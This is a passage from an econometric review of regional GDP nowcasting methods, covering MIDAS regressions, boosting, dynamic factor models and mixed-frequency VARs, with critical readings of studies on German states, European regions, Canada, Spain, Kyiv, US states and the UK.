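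The results themselves are a reason for caution. For Saxony one quarter ahead, weights based on past errors scored 0.582, while equal weights missed the top 20 and so scored no better than 0.797. For a gap that large, the models that did well last time would have to keep doing well unusually consistently. The weights based on past errors also worked best four quarters ahead, at 0.507, even though the latest known error at that horizon comes from a forecast made five quarters earlier.

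This makes 0.582 a poor guide to what a forecaster could have achieved at the time, although it doesn't prove that the weights used hindsight. Trimming the worst quarter of the models gives a more modest 0.740 for the same region and horizon, but the same doubt applies to that figure.

### Saxony, one indicator at a time

Henzel, Lehmann and Wohlrabe (2015), in *Nowcasting Regional GDP*, tested 353 monthly series for Saxony without combining them or extracting factors. They used bridge equations, averaging each monthly indicator over the quarter and then regressing quarterly growth on that average and on past growth. They filled in any missing months with forecasts from the indicator's own past values.

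Their first estimation sample had only 16 quarters, from 1998 to 2001, and grew by one quarter at a time. They made 46 forecasts each for the current quarter and the next one, up to 2013, and scored them by mean absolute error, which gives the 2009 crash less influence than RMSFE does. These are the errors in percentage points, for forecasts made shortly after the release of the previous quarter's GDP:

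| Forecast | Current quarter | Next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.455 | 0.863 |
| Average of the 353 indicator models | 0.486 | 0.779 |
| Best indicator model | 0.402 | 0.508 |

Only about a fifth of the indicators beat the autoregression for the current quarter, but about two thirds did for the next. The indicators' average error rose by 60% at the longer horizon, while the autoregression's rose by 90%. Last quarter's growth evidently predicted this quarter's fairly well but next quarter's badly.

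Lehmann and Wohlrabe's larger gains may partly reflect how far ahead they forecast. Their "one quarter ahead" forecast targets the second quarter after the last known GDP figure, as does Henzel and colleagues' forecast for the next quarter, and the autoregression is easy to beat at that distance.

The best model in the table was chosen in hindsight, because a forecaster in 2002 could not have known which of 353 indicators would perform best. The best indicator was the foreign turnover of German manufacturers for the current quarter and an OECD leading indicator for the next quarter. The change in the ifo business climate for Saxony was close behind the OECD indicator, at 0.510, so the regional survey did nearly as well as much broader data.

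Waiting for more data hardly helped. Between the release of one GDP figure and the next, about three months later, the smallest error for the current quarter fell only from 0.402 to 0.398. Henzel and colleagues contrast this with national forecasts, which often improve substantially once industrial production figures come out. They suggest the reason may be a lack of comparable monthly data for the German states.

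### MIDAS regressions for East Germany

A bridge equation gives each month of the quarter the same weight. A mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression estimates the weights instead, so that recent months can count for more. Claudio, Heinisch and Holtemöller (2019), in *Nowcasting East German GDP Growth*, used this form:

$$y_t = c + \sum_i \alpha_i y_{t-i} + \sum_j \beta_j x_{t-j} + \gamma\sum_{k=0}^{K} b_k\,z_{t-k/3} + \varepsilon_t$$

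Here $y_t$ is East German growth, $x_t$ is national growth and $z$ is a monthly indicator. The subscript $t-1/3$ means one month earlier. A common choice for the weights is the exponential Almon function:

$$b_k = \frac{\exp(\theta_1k + \theta_2k^2)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp(\theta_1j + \theta_2j^2)}$$

With $\theta_1 = -0.4$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and three months of data, the latest month gets 47% of the weight, the one before it 32% and the earliest 21%. The function has two parameters whether it covers three months or twelve, which leaves fewer coefficients to estimate from a short sample. An unrestricted version (U-MIDAS) gives every month its own coefficient, which is practical because a quarter has only three months. The two versions performed about equally well for East Germany.

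Claudio and colleagues ran a separate regression for each of up to 23 East German indicators, including surveys, orders, vacancies and unemployment. They used data from 1996 onwards and nowcast each of the 32 quarters from 2011 to 2018 in three monthly rounds. National growth for the current quarter was not yet known in these rounds, so they used their institute's forecast of it.

They then combined the nowcasts using equal weights and two kinds of performance-based weights. Unlike Lehmann and Wohlrabe, they state that the performance-based weights reflect past accuracy. The table shows RMSFEs relative to an autoregression whose typical error was about 0.56 points.

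| Nowcast | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National forecast, no regional indicators | 0.879 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| MIDAS, equal weights | 0.889 | 0.857 | 0.850 |
| MIDAS, weights from squared errors | 0.884 | 0.850 | 0.840 |
| MIDAS, weights from ranks | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.820 |
| True national growth, no regional indicators | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.781 |

Most of the gain comes from the national forecast. Adding regional indicators and averaging with equal weights did not make the nowcasts more accurate, and the best weights cut the error by only another 1.5% to 3.5%. Knowing true national growth, which forecasters don't have in time, would have helped more than all 23 regional indicators did.

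Claudio and colleagues also found that the value of regional data depends on the time of year. Statistical offices publish East German GDP only twice a year, and in the second and fourth quarters the MIDAS models did not beat the model that uses the national forecast.

The table also adds to the doubt about Lehmann and Wohlrabe's weights. Here, weights based on past squared errors improved on equal weights by about 1% at most, compared with at least 27% in Lehmann and Wohlrabe's one-quarter-ahead results for Saxony. The studies differ in region, period and horizon, and Claudio and colleagues do not discount old errors, but it is hard to see how these differences could explain such a large gap.

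### A more direct contest in Baden-Württemberg

Kuck and Schweikert (2021), in *Forecasting Baden‐Württemberg's GDP growth*, compared combined MIDAS forecasts with a dynamic factor model that uses both monthly and quarterly data. They tested backcasts and nowcasts made from regional, national and global predictors. Both approaches beat simple time series benchmarks. They were surprised to find that averages of MIDAS regressions with one predictor each could outperform the factor model.

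This is better evidence against factor models than their near absence from Lehmann and Wohlrabe's lists. A mixed-frequency factor model can use the newest monthly data, so the missing quarter of surveys cannot explain why it performed worse. But the evidence comes from only one state, which has an unusually large manufacturing sector and good survey coverage.

### Boosting

Both combinations and factor models use every indicator. Boosting instead builds one forecasting equation step by step, adding a little of the most useful indicator each time. Lehmann and Wohlrabe (2016), in *Boosting and Regional Economic Forecasting*, applied it to the same three regions with about 200 to 230 monthly indicators for each. The algorithm works like this:

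1. Start with average growth as the forecast for every quarter.
2. Compute the errors that this forecast leaves.
3. Regress those errors on each indicator separately, and on past growth.
4. Pick the variable that explains the errors best, and add 10% of its estimated effect to the forecast.
5. Return to step 2 until a set number of rounds is over.

Because boosting takes small steps, stopping early shrinks the coefficients. Suppose orders are the best variable in every round and their full coefficient is 0.8. The coefficient is 0.08 after one round, 0.52 after ten and 0.74 after 25. Variables that the algorithm never picks keep a coefficient of zero.

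The forecasts cover 2006 to 2013, again with 32 per horizon. The target is growth from the same quarter a year earlier, and the benchmark is an autoregression with one lag.

| Region | 1 quarter | 2 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Saxony | 0.894 | 1.021 |
| Baden-Württemberg | 0.706 | 0.757 |
| Eastern Germany | 0.790 | 0.894 |

At three and four quarters, boosting beat the benchmark only in Baden-Württemberg.

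These scores also clearly benefit from hindsight. Lehmann and Wohlrabe tried every limit from 1 to 100 rounds and kept the one that gave the smallest forecast error one quarter ahead. The limits were 25 for Saxony, 30 for Eastern Germany and 100 for Baden-Württemberg. An information criterion then chose the number of rounds within the limit, so the forecasts were only partly tuned to the outcomes. But a forecaster in 2006 would not have known which limit to choose for each region.

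Boosting has a practical advantage over factors because it shows which indicators matter. In Saxony, the one-quarter-ahead model included new orders in the state's industrial construction in 91% of the forecast rounds and ifo expectations in its wholesale trade in 75%. In Baden-Württemberg, it always included job vacancies. Boosting never selected price indices in any region. Lehmann and Wohlrabe did not run factor models or forecast combinations on the same data, so their results don't show whether boosting is more accurate than either.

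### Why an average of small models may do better

Averaging helps when models make different mistakes. If $K$ forecasts each have a typical error of $s$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the mean squared error of their average is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

When the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging 23 forecasts cuts the typical error by 5%, and averaging 285 cuts it by hardly any more. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging 23 would cut it by 28%.

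In the second round of Claudio and colleagues' test, a single MIDAS model typically had a relative RMSFE of about 0.90, while the equally weighted average of the models' forecasts had one of 0.857. This 5% improvement implies a correlation of about 0.9 between the models' errors. Such similar errors make sense, since every model contained the same national forecast and past growth, and no model could foresee a shock that none of the indicators had picked up.

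So averaging by itself produces a modest gain. Its other advantage is that it takes the target into account, which principal components do not. Suppose each small model regresses growth on one standardized indicator. The average forecast is then

$$\bar y + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat\beta_i x_i$$

where $\bar y$ is average growth. This is an index of all the indicators, much like a factor, except that each weight depends on how closely the indicator has tracked growth.

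In the earlier example with three interest rates and two series on orders, the first principal component missed the orders, the series that mattered for output. The averaged forecast would give interest rates weights near zero and respond to orders, and it would not require choosing a number of factors.

However, it would respond too weakly. If each orders series has a correlation of 0.5 with growth, and growth is standardized too, its weight in the average is 0.5/5 = 0.1. A regression on both series would give each a weight of 0.31. In a long sample, a model with two factors would get the size of the response right, because its second factor captures orders and least squares estimates how strongly growth responds to it.

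In a sample of 28 quarters, the weak response also gives some protection against chance correlations. An interest rate with no real connection to growth will typically get a coefficient of about 0.19 in either direction by chance, and averaging reduces this to 0.04. Unlike an average of small models, a factor model has no such protection if the forecaster includes a useless factor, and 28 quarters are too few to be sure which factors are useless.

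An obvious remedy is to average factor models as well. Lehmann and Wohlrabe combined only the one-indicator forecasts, so they compared averages of dozens or hundreds of models with individual factor models. An equally weighted average of all 72 factor models, with the latest surveys included, would have been a fairer comparison. It might still have been less accurate, since the 72 models share the same data and probably make very similar errors.

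### The nowcasts for Baden-Württemberg

Baden-Württemberg now has a regularly published nowcast. The Institute for Applied Economic Research (IAW) in Tübingen produces it for the state's economics ministry, together with Karsten Schweikert of the University of Hohenheim, who co-wrote the MIDAS comparison. IAW's *Economic forecasts for Baden-Württemberg 2021* (2026) puts growth at 0.4% in the third quarter of 2026 and 0.3% in each of the next two quarters. If these figures are right, the state is coming out of a recession that hit it harder than Germany as a whole in 2024 and 2025.

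IAW keeps its past forecasts online, back to the first quarter of 2022, but without a summary of their errors, so readers can check them only roughly against its later commentary. In early 2025, after a slump at the end of 2024, IAW's *Economic forecasts for Baden-Württemberg 2021* (2025) forecast growth of 0.4% and 0.3% for two quarters of 2025 and warned that the figures were uncertain. IAW now describes 2025 as having a modest upturn in some quarters but negative growth overall.

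Growth for 2025 as a whole could have been negative even if both quarterly forecasts were exactly right, because a slump late in one year lowers annual growth in the next. A proper evaluation would compare each nowcast with the growth rate for the same quarter, both as first published and after revision.

Past tests suggest that errors could easily be larger than the growth rates IAW is forecasting. In Lehmann and Wohlrabe's study, the typical error for Baden-Württemberg one quarter ahead was 1.7 percentage points for the autoregression and about 1 point for the best combination of forecasts. Those figures include the crash of 2009, so errors in ordinary quarters should be smaller. But the typical error would have to be well below half a point before a nowcast of 0.4% could give much confidence that the economy is growing.

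## How well do factor models work for regions in other countries?

Barbaglia and colleagues ran the widest test of a factor model on regional output, covering 162 regions in 12 euro-area countries. They used the model described earlier, which combines annual regional figures with quarterly national ones, and it beat a simple benchmark in all but five regions. Studies of Canada, Spain and Ukraine cover far fewer regions, and the Spanish and Ukrainian studies don't compare their models with a benchmark.

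### 162 regions in Europe

Barbaglia and colleagues nowcast annual GVA growth for each year from 2016 to 2021, which gives six nowcasts per region. For each target year, the model used regional growth through two years before and national growth for all four quarters of the target year. The fourth-quarter national figure only comes out early in the next year, so the nowcasts are estimates for a year that has just ended.

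The benchmark was a random walk, which repeats the region's last published growth rate. The model was more accurate than the benchmark in 97% of the regions, as measured by CRPS, with an average gain of about 37%. The five exceptions were in Finland, Ireland and Portugal. Greece had the largest gains, at about 60%, and Spain the smallest, at just under 5%.

The average gain is 37% if every region counts equally. The country scores weight regions by their GVA, and the best score for each country averages 0.76, a gain of 24%. A footnote in the preprint gives the average gain as 30%. Forecasts probably improved more for small regions than for large ones, perhaps because a single mine or factory can dominate a small region's growth for a year, and the random walk then predicts the same growth two years later.

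These figures are all from the 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Barbaglia and colleagues call the nowcasts reliable but give no accuracy figures. That version also adds a country, which may have changed the results a little.

### Choosing the number of factors

Barbaglia and colleagues ran the model for each country with each number of factors from one to ten, or up to the number of regions if the country had fewer than ten. The table shows the CRPS relative to the random walk, with the number of factors in parentheses.

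| Country | One factor | Rule of thumb | Best number | Largest number tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.55 | 0.41 (3) | 0.40 (6) | 0.48 (10) |
| Slovakia | 0.77 | 0.57 (2) | 0.57 (2) | 0.62 (4) |
| Italy | 1.00 | 0.78 (4) | 0.73 (5) | 0.86 (10) |
| Germany | 1.15 | 0.76 (4) | 0.74 (7) | 0.83 (10) |
| Ireland | 0.77 | 0.74 (2) | 0.74 (2) | 0.79 (3) |
| Belgium | 1.03 | 0.80 (3) | 0.75 (4) | 1.07 (10) |
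| France | 1.11 | 0.85 (4) | 0.76 (6) | 0.86 (10) |
| Austria | 1.18 | 0.90 (3) | 0.85 (5) | 0.93 (9) |
| Finland | 1.26 | 1.12 (2) | 0.88 (5) | 0.88 (5) |
| Netherlands | 1.27 | 1.04 (3) | 0.88 (7) | 0.94 (10) |
| Portugal | 1.27 | 1.11 (2) | 0.90 (6) | 0.94 (7) |
| Spain | 1.42 | 1.11 (3) | 0.95 (7) | 1.02 (10) |
| Average | 1.07 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

In nearly every country, the error falls as the model gains factors, levels off and then rises. Finland is the exception because its best number of factors equals its number of regions, so the model does not condense anything.

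Using too few factors reduced accuracy more than using too many. With one factor, the model was less accurate than the random walk in eight countries. Short samples usually favour small models, but the factors here have to reproduce the growth of every region in the country, whereas in an ordinary factor forecast they only summarize the predictors. A single factor can only give the regions scaled copies of one curve. Adding factors also does fairly little harm in this model because of its horseshoe prior.

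Larger countries tended to need more factors, but not in proportion to their number of regions. Barbaglia and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb:

$$Q^* = \lceil \log N \rceil$$

Here $N$ is the number of regions, and the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. They write that the rule often comes extremely close to the best result, but do not give the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, which the table uses, the rule gives two factors for 3 to 7 regions, three for 8 to 20 and four for 21 to 54. With these numbers of factors, the model does worse than the random walk in Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain, and its average score is no better than with the largest number of factors tried. Logarithms to base 2 work better, with an average score of 0.80. Either way, the rule comes from the same 12 countries, so its fit to them is weak evidence of how well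 it would do elsewhere.

The headline results have a similar problem. For each country, Barbaglia and colleagues chose the number of factors that scored best on average over 2016 to 2021, then reported the model's accuracy for those same years. A forecaster at the start of that period could not have known which number would do best.

A rough check using the table of results suggests that tuning the number of factors for each country added little. The average score is 0.76 with tuning and 0.78 with five factors in every country, or as many as it has regions if that is fewer. Five was also chosen in hindsight, though, and a cautious forecaster who settled on two would have scored 0.92. Using enough factors improves the forecasts a lot, but the test doesn't show how a forecaster could have known in 2016 how many were enough.

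### What the random walk leaves out

A random walk can be an easy benchmark to beat. If growth rates two years apart are unrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the random walk's error is

$$\text{Var}(y_t - y_{t-2}) = 2\sigma^2$$

Always forecasting average growth gives an error variance of only $\sigma^2$, so the typical error is 29% smaller than a random walk's. A gain of 24% or 37% over a random walk could therefore come entirely from forecasts that stay close to the average.

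Barbaglia and colleagues also tried an AR(1), which partly answers this. Its forecasts move towards average growth when growth is not persistent, yet they were no better than the random walk's, so predicting the average was probably not enough. But at the start of the test, there were little more than a dozen annual growth rates per region for estimating the AR(1), so its coefficients must have been imprecise.

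Neither benchmark uses national data, which is the more serious gap. At the time of each nowcast, the factor model already includes national growth for the whole target year, while the random walk uses regional growth from two years earlier. A forecaster could get much of the same information without a factor model by assigning every region the national growth rate.

Barbaglia and colleagues do not report that comparison. In Claudio and colleagues' test for East Germany, knowing true national growth cut the error of an autoregression by about 22%, even without any regional indicators. This is close to the 24% gain in the weighted European scores, although the target and the benchmark were different. The European test is good evidence that up-to-date national data improve regional nowcasts, but much weaker evidence that a factor model is the best way to use them.

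### Canadian provinces

Canada is a better place to test regional indicators, because it has many of them. Chernis, Cheung and Velasco (2017), in *A Three-Frequency Dynamic Factor Model for Nowcasting Canadian Provincial GDP Growth*, used about 35 series per province. About 20 were provincial, such as employment, retail sales and housing starts, another ten or so were national, and five were international. For Alberta they added the price of local crude oil and the number of drilling rigs.

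Statistics Canada publishes provincial GDP at market prices once a year, 11 months after the year ends. It publishes GDP at basic prices, which corresponds to GVA, after only five months. The growth rates of the two measures can differ by close to a percentage point. Chernis and colleagues treat the basic-price figure as the market-price figure plus noise, so their model's estimate of market-price GDP relies heavily on the earlier figure but doesn't have to match it.

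Their monthly model measures growth from the same month a year earlier, so annual growth depends on 12 equally weighted monthly values. Measuring growth from one month to the next would have required 23 months with triangular weights. They estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood on data starting in 1981 and made their first forecasts for 2000, so they could score the forecasts against 15 annual outcomes.

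For each target year, the model produced forecasts during the year before, nowcasts during the year itself, and backcasts from January until the official figure came out in November. Chernis and colleagues compared it with an AR(1) and with an average of MIDAS regressions that used one indicator each. They show the errors only in charts, but the pattern is clear enough:

- For forecasts of the next year, the AR(1) was hard to beat and sometimes did better than both of the larger models.
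- The factor model improved most during the target year, and in most regions this was also when it had its biggest lead over MIDAS. In Ontario it had no clear lead.
- The release of basic-price GDP in May improved every model's backcasts, but it helped the factor model less than the others.

The Canadian result is more favourable to factor models than Kuck and Schweikert's result for Baden-Württemberg, where averaged MIDAS regressions could outperform the factor model. The factor model can combine monthly, quarterly and annual data in one system, which may help more with the annual Canadian target than with quarterly growth.

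Chernis and colleagues also compared the full data set with a smaller one that contained provincial series and national GDP. The table shows the RMSFE with the smaller set divided by the RMSFE with the full set, so values below 1 mean that the smaller set gave more accurate forecasts.

| Estimate | Quebec | Ontario | Prairies | Atlantic | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest forecast | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
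| Earliest nowcast | 1.04 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Mid-year nowcast | 0.43 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Earliest backcast | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Final backcast | 0.55 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Chernis and colleagues found that national and international series helped most with early forecasts, and provincial series with later nowcasts and backcasts. Kopoin and colleagues found nearly the opposite for Canada, with national and international series more useful at horizons below a year. Chernis and colleagues suggest that foreign business cycles take time to reach Canada, so foreign series contain some information about next year. The two studies also define the smaller data set differently, and Chernis and colleagues' version includes national GDP, which already covers much of what the national series could add once the year is under way.

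Quebec's figure of 0.43 may be so low partly because the Quebec data in the test already reflected the annual GDP figures that the model was trying to predict. Quebec's own statistical institute publishes monthly and quarterly GDP estimates and revises them to agree with Statistics Canada's annual figure once that is out. Chernis and colleagues used the revised estimates. Both data sets contain these series, but they make up a larger share of the smaller one. The effect may be limited, since Chernis and colleagues found that new releases of these estimates barely changed the nowcasts.

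They measured this by splitting each change in the nowcast into contributions from individual releases:

$$\text{new nowcast} - \text{old nowcast} = \sum_j b_j\,(x_j - \hat x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the published figure, $\hat x_j$ is the figure the model expected, and $b_j$ is the release's weight. With a weight of 0.4, for instance, employment growth half a point above expectations raises the nowcast by 0.2 points. Apart from basic-price GDP, Canada's monthly Labour Force Survey had the largest effect. In Ontario, each release moved the nowcast by about 0.35 points on average.

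The model works much better for large provinces than for small ones. With provincial data, its activity indicator explains 91% of the variance of annual growth in Ontario and 94% in Quebec, but only 22% in Nova Scotia and 33% in Newfoundland and Labrador. These figures measure fit over the whole sample, which makes any model look better than it would in real forecasting. In 2002, growth in the Atlantic region jumped because the Terra Nova oil platform started production off Newfoundland. No common factor would have captured that jump, because hardly any other series moved with it.

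Combining the four Atlantic provinces raises the explained share to about 35%, because some of the local shocks cancel out. Chernis and colleagues therefore report their main results for five large regions instead of ten provinces. This is sensible for following the national economy, but it does not help Nova Scotia's government forecast the province's own GDP.

### Four Spanish regions

Barbaglia and colleagues' model gained least in Spain, which has good monthly regional data that the model does not use. Gil, Leiva-Leon and colleagues (2019) built a small model around those data for Andalusia, Catalonia, Madrid and the Valencian Community in *An Application of Dynamic Factor Models to Nowcast Regional Economic Activity*.

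Each region has its own model with a single factor and five monthly indicators: Social Security registrations, industrial production, retail trade, services activity and registrations of commercial vehicles. Gil and colleagues estimated the models with Gibbs sampling because they found regional data noisy and full of outliers, and expected conventional estimates to change erratically whenever a new figure arrived.

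The target is quarterly GDP growth. Spain's national statistical office publishes only annual regional accounts, so the quarterly figures come from two other kinds of source. Eleven regional statistical institutes compile their own, using methods that are not fully comparable. The Independent Authority for Fiscal Responsibility (AIReF), Spain's budget watchdog, estimates quarterly GDP for every region by a common method.

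Social Security registrations track these figures closely. Their correlation with GDP growth is between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the region, the source and how growth is measured. Some of this correlation may arise because AIReF estimates its quarterly figures partly from monthly regional indicators. A model that predicts the figures well may therefore only be reproducing AIReF's method.

Gil and colleagues track their daily nowcasts for the third and fourth quarters of 2018 and compare them with the GDP figures published later. The nowcasts generally became closer and steadier as the release date approached, and those for Spain as a whole were slightly more accurate than those for the regions. But the study doesn't report average errors or compare the nowcasts with a benchmark. Growth changed by no more than a few tenths of a point in those two quarters, so a forecast of no change in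 growth would also have been close.

The Banco de España nevertheless adopted the model. Artola, Gil and colleagues, in *Real-time regional GDP forecasting*, describe it as a tool the bank uses for short-term forecasts of Spain's largest regions. By now the bank should have several years of nowcasts made before the outcomes were known, which would be far better evidence than two quarters from 2018.

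### Kyiv, with very little data

Ukraine is close to the limit of what these models can handle. *Real-Time Nowcasting of Kyiv's Regional GRP Using Google Trends and Mixed-Frequency Data* (Drin and Zhuravlova, 2026) uses 18 annual figures for Kyiv's gross regional product (GRP, another name for regional GDP), from 2004 to 2021. The official figures take 10 to 16 months to appear, and the war has disrupted the production of statistics since 2022.

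Most of their indicators are short. Monthly data on construction start in 2012 and on wages in 2016, and the weekly Google search data begin only in 2020. To extract factors from such an incomplete table, Drin and Zhuravlova used a version of principal components that fills the gaps as it goes:

1. Fill each missing value with a first guess.
2. Extract principal components from the completed table.
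3. Replace the guesses with the values that the factors and loadings imply.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Two competing methods instead build the factors from a large block of the table with no gaps. Neither worked on the full data set, because no such block was large enough. This is the study's most useful practical finding, since many regional data sets have the same problem.

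Drin and Zhuravlova's accuracy results are hard to interpret because they scored the model on how well it predicted growth in a quarterly series they had interpolated from annual GRP. For the interpolation, they chose the smoothest series whose quarters add up to each annual total, without using any quarterly indicator.

Smoothing makes each quarter depend on later years as well. Suppose output totals 400 in the first year. If the second year's total is also 400, every quarter is 100. If the second year's total is 440, the path that minimizes squared changes between quarters runs like this:

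| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 100.5 | 103.2 | 400 |
| Year 2 | 106.8 | 109.5 | 111.4 | 112.3 | 440 |

The estimate for the last quarter of year 1 is 3.2% higher only because of what happened in year 2. If Drin and Zhuravlova smoothed the whole sample once before the test, as their description suggests, they fitted the model to past quarters that already contained information about the future. A smooth path is also easy to predict a quarter or two ahead, because each quarter's growth is similar to the last.

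With the gap-filling method, the typical error was 0.33 percentage points at the two-quarter horizon, 2.5 points at four quarters and 2.1 points at 24 quarters. Errors normally grow with the horizon, so the drop between four and 24 quarters looks odd. Drin and Zhuravlova also describe the test period as the final 20% of the observations, which would be about 14 quarters, too few for a horizon of 24. The horizons may be the lengths of different test periods. If so, the error of 0.33 points comes from only two quarters.

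The study compares methods of extracting factors only with each other, not with a random walk or an autoregression. It also gives no results for two of its main claims, that regional factors improve nowcasts until national GDP is available and that Google searches add useful information. The search data overlap with the GRP figures for two years at most. When Drin and Zhuravlova dropped the weekly search data and several other weak series, the typical error fell from 2.1 to 2.0 points.

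### Tracking activity in US states

The best-known regional factor models are for US states, and they mostly produce an index of current economic activity rather than a GDP forecast. A GDP forecast uses the factor as an input, and its error can be calculated once GDP is published. An activity index is the estimated factor itself, and no statistical office publishes a true value of economic activity to compare it with, so its RMSFE cannot be computed.

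The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes a monthly index for each of the 50 states. The index combines payroll employment, average hours worked in manufacturing, the unemployment rate, and inflation-adjusted wages and proprietors' income (*State Coincident Indexes*). The bank uses the Kalman filter to extract what the four series have in common (*The Effectiveness of the State Coincident Indexes*).

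The Philadelphia Fed sets the long-run trend of each state's index to match the trend of the state's GDP. Its *Changes to Methodology* (2024) describes one such adjustment, which used annual GDP for 1997 to 2023. Similar growth in a state's index and its GDP over 20 years is therefore a result of the method, not evidence that the index is accurate. Whether the index tracks GDP can be tested only on the shorter swings around the trend.

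Those swings can differ for good reason, because all four inputs describe work and earnings. In a state where oil makes up 15% of GDP but 3% of employment, a 20% fall in oil production would lower GDP by 3%, but employment would not change if companies kept their workers. The index would then track GDP poorly that year while still accurately reflecting how easily people in the state could find a job.

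In *Tracking Weekly State-Level Economic Conditions*, Baumeister, Leiva-Leon and Sims (2024) built weekly indexes for all 50 US states going back to 1987, using mixed-frequency dynamic factor models with weekly, monthly and quarterly series on many parts of each state's economy. They found large differences between states in the length, depth and timing of business cycles. They also used the indexes to study what caused the economic collapse during the pandemic and how well federal policy worked. Even quarterly data would be too coarse to follow a collapse that happened within a few weeks.

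Baumeister and colleagues explain on their website, *Weekly State-Level Economic Conditions*, that they put these indexes on a common scale matched to four-quarter growth in US real GDP, with zero standing for the nation's long-run growth rate. This makes states easy to compare, but it means that a reading of −2 for Ohio is not a nowcast of Ohio's GDP growth. To get one, a forecaster would have to regress the state's GDP growth on the index and test the result against a benchmark, as with any other predictor.

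### When the gains are larger

Across these studies, factor models gain most when official output figures are old and other data are recent. In Canada, the factor model's advantage came mainly in forecasts made during the target year, after monthly data for that year had begun to arrive. An AR(1) was hard to beat in forecasts for the next year. The large gains in Europe were measured against a benchmark that used growth from two years earlier. In Lehmann and Wohlrabe's tests for the German states, quarterly GDP was available much sooner, and factor models had much less of an advantage over an autoregression.

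A good early indicator makes forecasts more accurate, but it may help simpler models more than factor models, as basic-price GDP did in Canada. If a single series closely tracks the official figure, a regression on that series alone may be enough.

Large regions with many industries are easier to forecast accurately, as Ontario and Quebec show, but a factor model can still improve more on a benchmark in a small region. Both the factor model and a random walk miss most local shocks there, but the random walk also carries those shocks into a later forecast.

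The number of regions in a country does not explain much of the variation in gains. Greece has 13 regions and the Netherlands has 12, yet the best gain was 60% in Greece and 12% in the Netherlands. Barbaglia and colleagues do not test what accounts for such differences.

US states would be a good test of how much the publication delay matters, because their GDP figures are quarterly and fairly prompt. Researchers could withhold recent figures from both the model and the benchmark, first for a quarter, then for a year and then for two. If the delay is the main reason for the large European gains, the model's lead over the benchmark should grow as the delay lengthens.

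## Do models of all regions at once forecast better?

Modelling all regions together can make forecasts about 10% more accurate than modelling each region alone, but much of the gain seems to come from national information. For the German states, a forecast based only on past national growth beat a more complex model of all 16.

The two main ways to use the other regions without extracting factors are vector autoregressions (VARs) and panel regressions. A VAR has an equation for each region, in which growth depends on the past growth of every region. A panel regression has one equation with the same coefficients for all regions, so pooling their data partly makes up for the shortness of each series.

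### A mixed-frequency VAR for the UK

Official GVA figures for the 12 UK regions were for a long time only annual and came out about a year late. Koop, McIntyre and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Output Growth in the United Kingdom*, estimated quarterly growth back to 1970 with the model

$$y_t = \Phi_0 + \Phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \Phi_7 y_{t-7} + u_t$$

The vector $y_t$ contains quarterly growth in the UK and its 12 regions, along with UK inflation, the Bank of England's interest rate, the exchange rate and the oil price. As in Barbaglia and colleagues' factor model, triangular weights connect the quarterly regional rates to the annual figures, and an adding-up constraint connects them to UK growth. The constraint allows for an error because North Sea oil and gas count towards UK output but not towards any region's.

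Each region's equation also includes the region's quarterly unemployment rate and a quarterly survey of its businesses. This is an advantage over the European model, which has no regional data more frequent than annual.

With 17 variables and seven lags, the VAR has 17 × 17 × 7 = 2,023 lag coefficients, but the data include only about 50 annual figures per region. Koop and colleagues use a Dirichlet-Laplace prior, which shrinks each coefficient towards zero by an amount estimated from the data.

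The model's estimates of Scottish growth had a correlation of 0.91 in nominal terms and 0.78 in real terms with the Scottish government's own quarterly figures, which the model does not use. More checks of this kind are now possible because the UK's statistical office began publishing quarterly output for the regions in September 2019, though the data go back only to 2012 (Koop et al., 2020, *Reconciled estimates and nowcasts of regional output in the UK*).

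Koop and colleagues tested their nowcasts on annual nominal growth for 2000 to 2017, updating them every quarter. The table compares the nowcasts with a separate AR(1) for each region and averages the results over the 12 regions. The last column shows the probability density the model assigned to the actual outcome, relative to the AR(1), so higher is better.

| Nowcast made in | Relative RMSFE | Relative density |
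|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of the target year | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Fourth quarter of the target year | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| First quarter of the next year | 0.93 | 1.26 |
| Third quarter of the next year | 0.81 | 1.36 |
| Fourth quarter of the next year | 0.70 | 1.43 |

UK growth for the whole target year becomes available in the first quarter of the next year. Koop and colleagues report particularly large improvements at that point. The density forecasts did improve, but the typical error was no smaller than nine months earlier. It fell substantially only in the second half of the next year, when the official regional figures were at most four months away. Koop and colleagues suggest late nowcasts may benefit from revisions to the UK data.

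Without shrinkage, adding the other regions made forecasts worse. A VAR with one lag, estimated on annual regional data, had a typical error 32% larger than the AR(1)'s. It estimates 13 coefficients per region from a few dozen observations.

Koop and colleagues also used the model to measure how strongly the regions affect each other. A region's own shocks account for about 80% of the variance of its forecast error one quarter ahead, but typically less than 10% five years ahead. Koop and colleagues interpret this drop as growth gradually spilling over between regions. But the same calculation attributes about 81% of the variance in the oil price five years ahead to shocks in the UK's regions, which is hardly believable. The five-year figures are therefore poor evidence of spillovers.

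### Monthly GDP for the US states

*Monthly GDP Growth Estimates for the U.S. States* (Koop, McIntyre and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to the 50 states and Washington, DC. The model combines 51 state growth rates with 14 national series. With five lags, each equation has 325 lag coefficients, and the full model has over 21,000. The model uses a horseshoe prior, as Barbaglia and colleagues' model does.

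State GDP is annual before 2005 and quarterly afterwards. Linking annual growth directly to monthly growth requires triangular weights on 23 monthly growth rates, and Koop and colleagues estimate that their analysis would then take months or years to run on a good personal computer. So they first estimate quarterly growth from the annual figures, then monthly growth from the quarterly ones.

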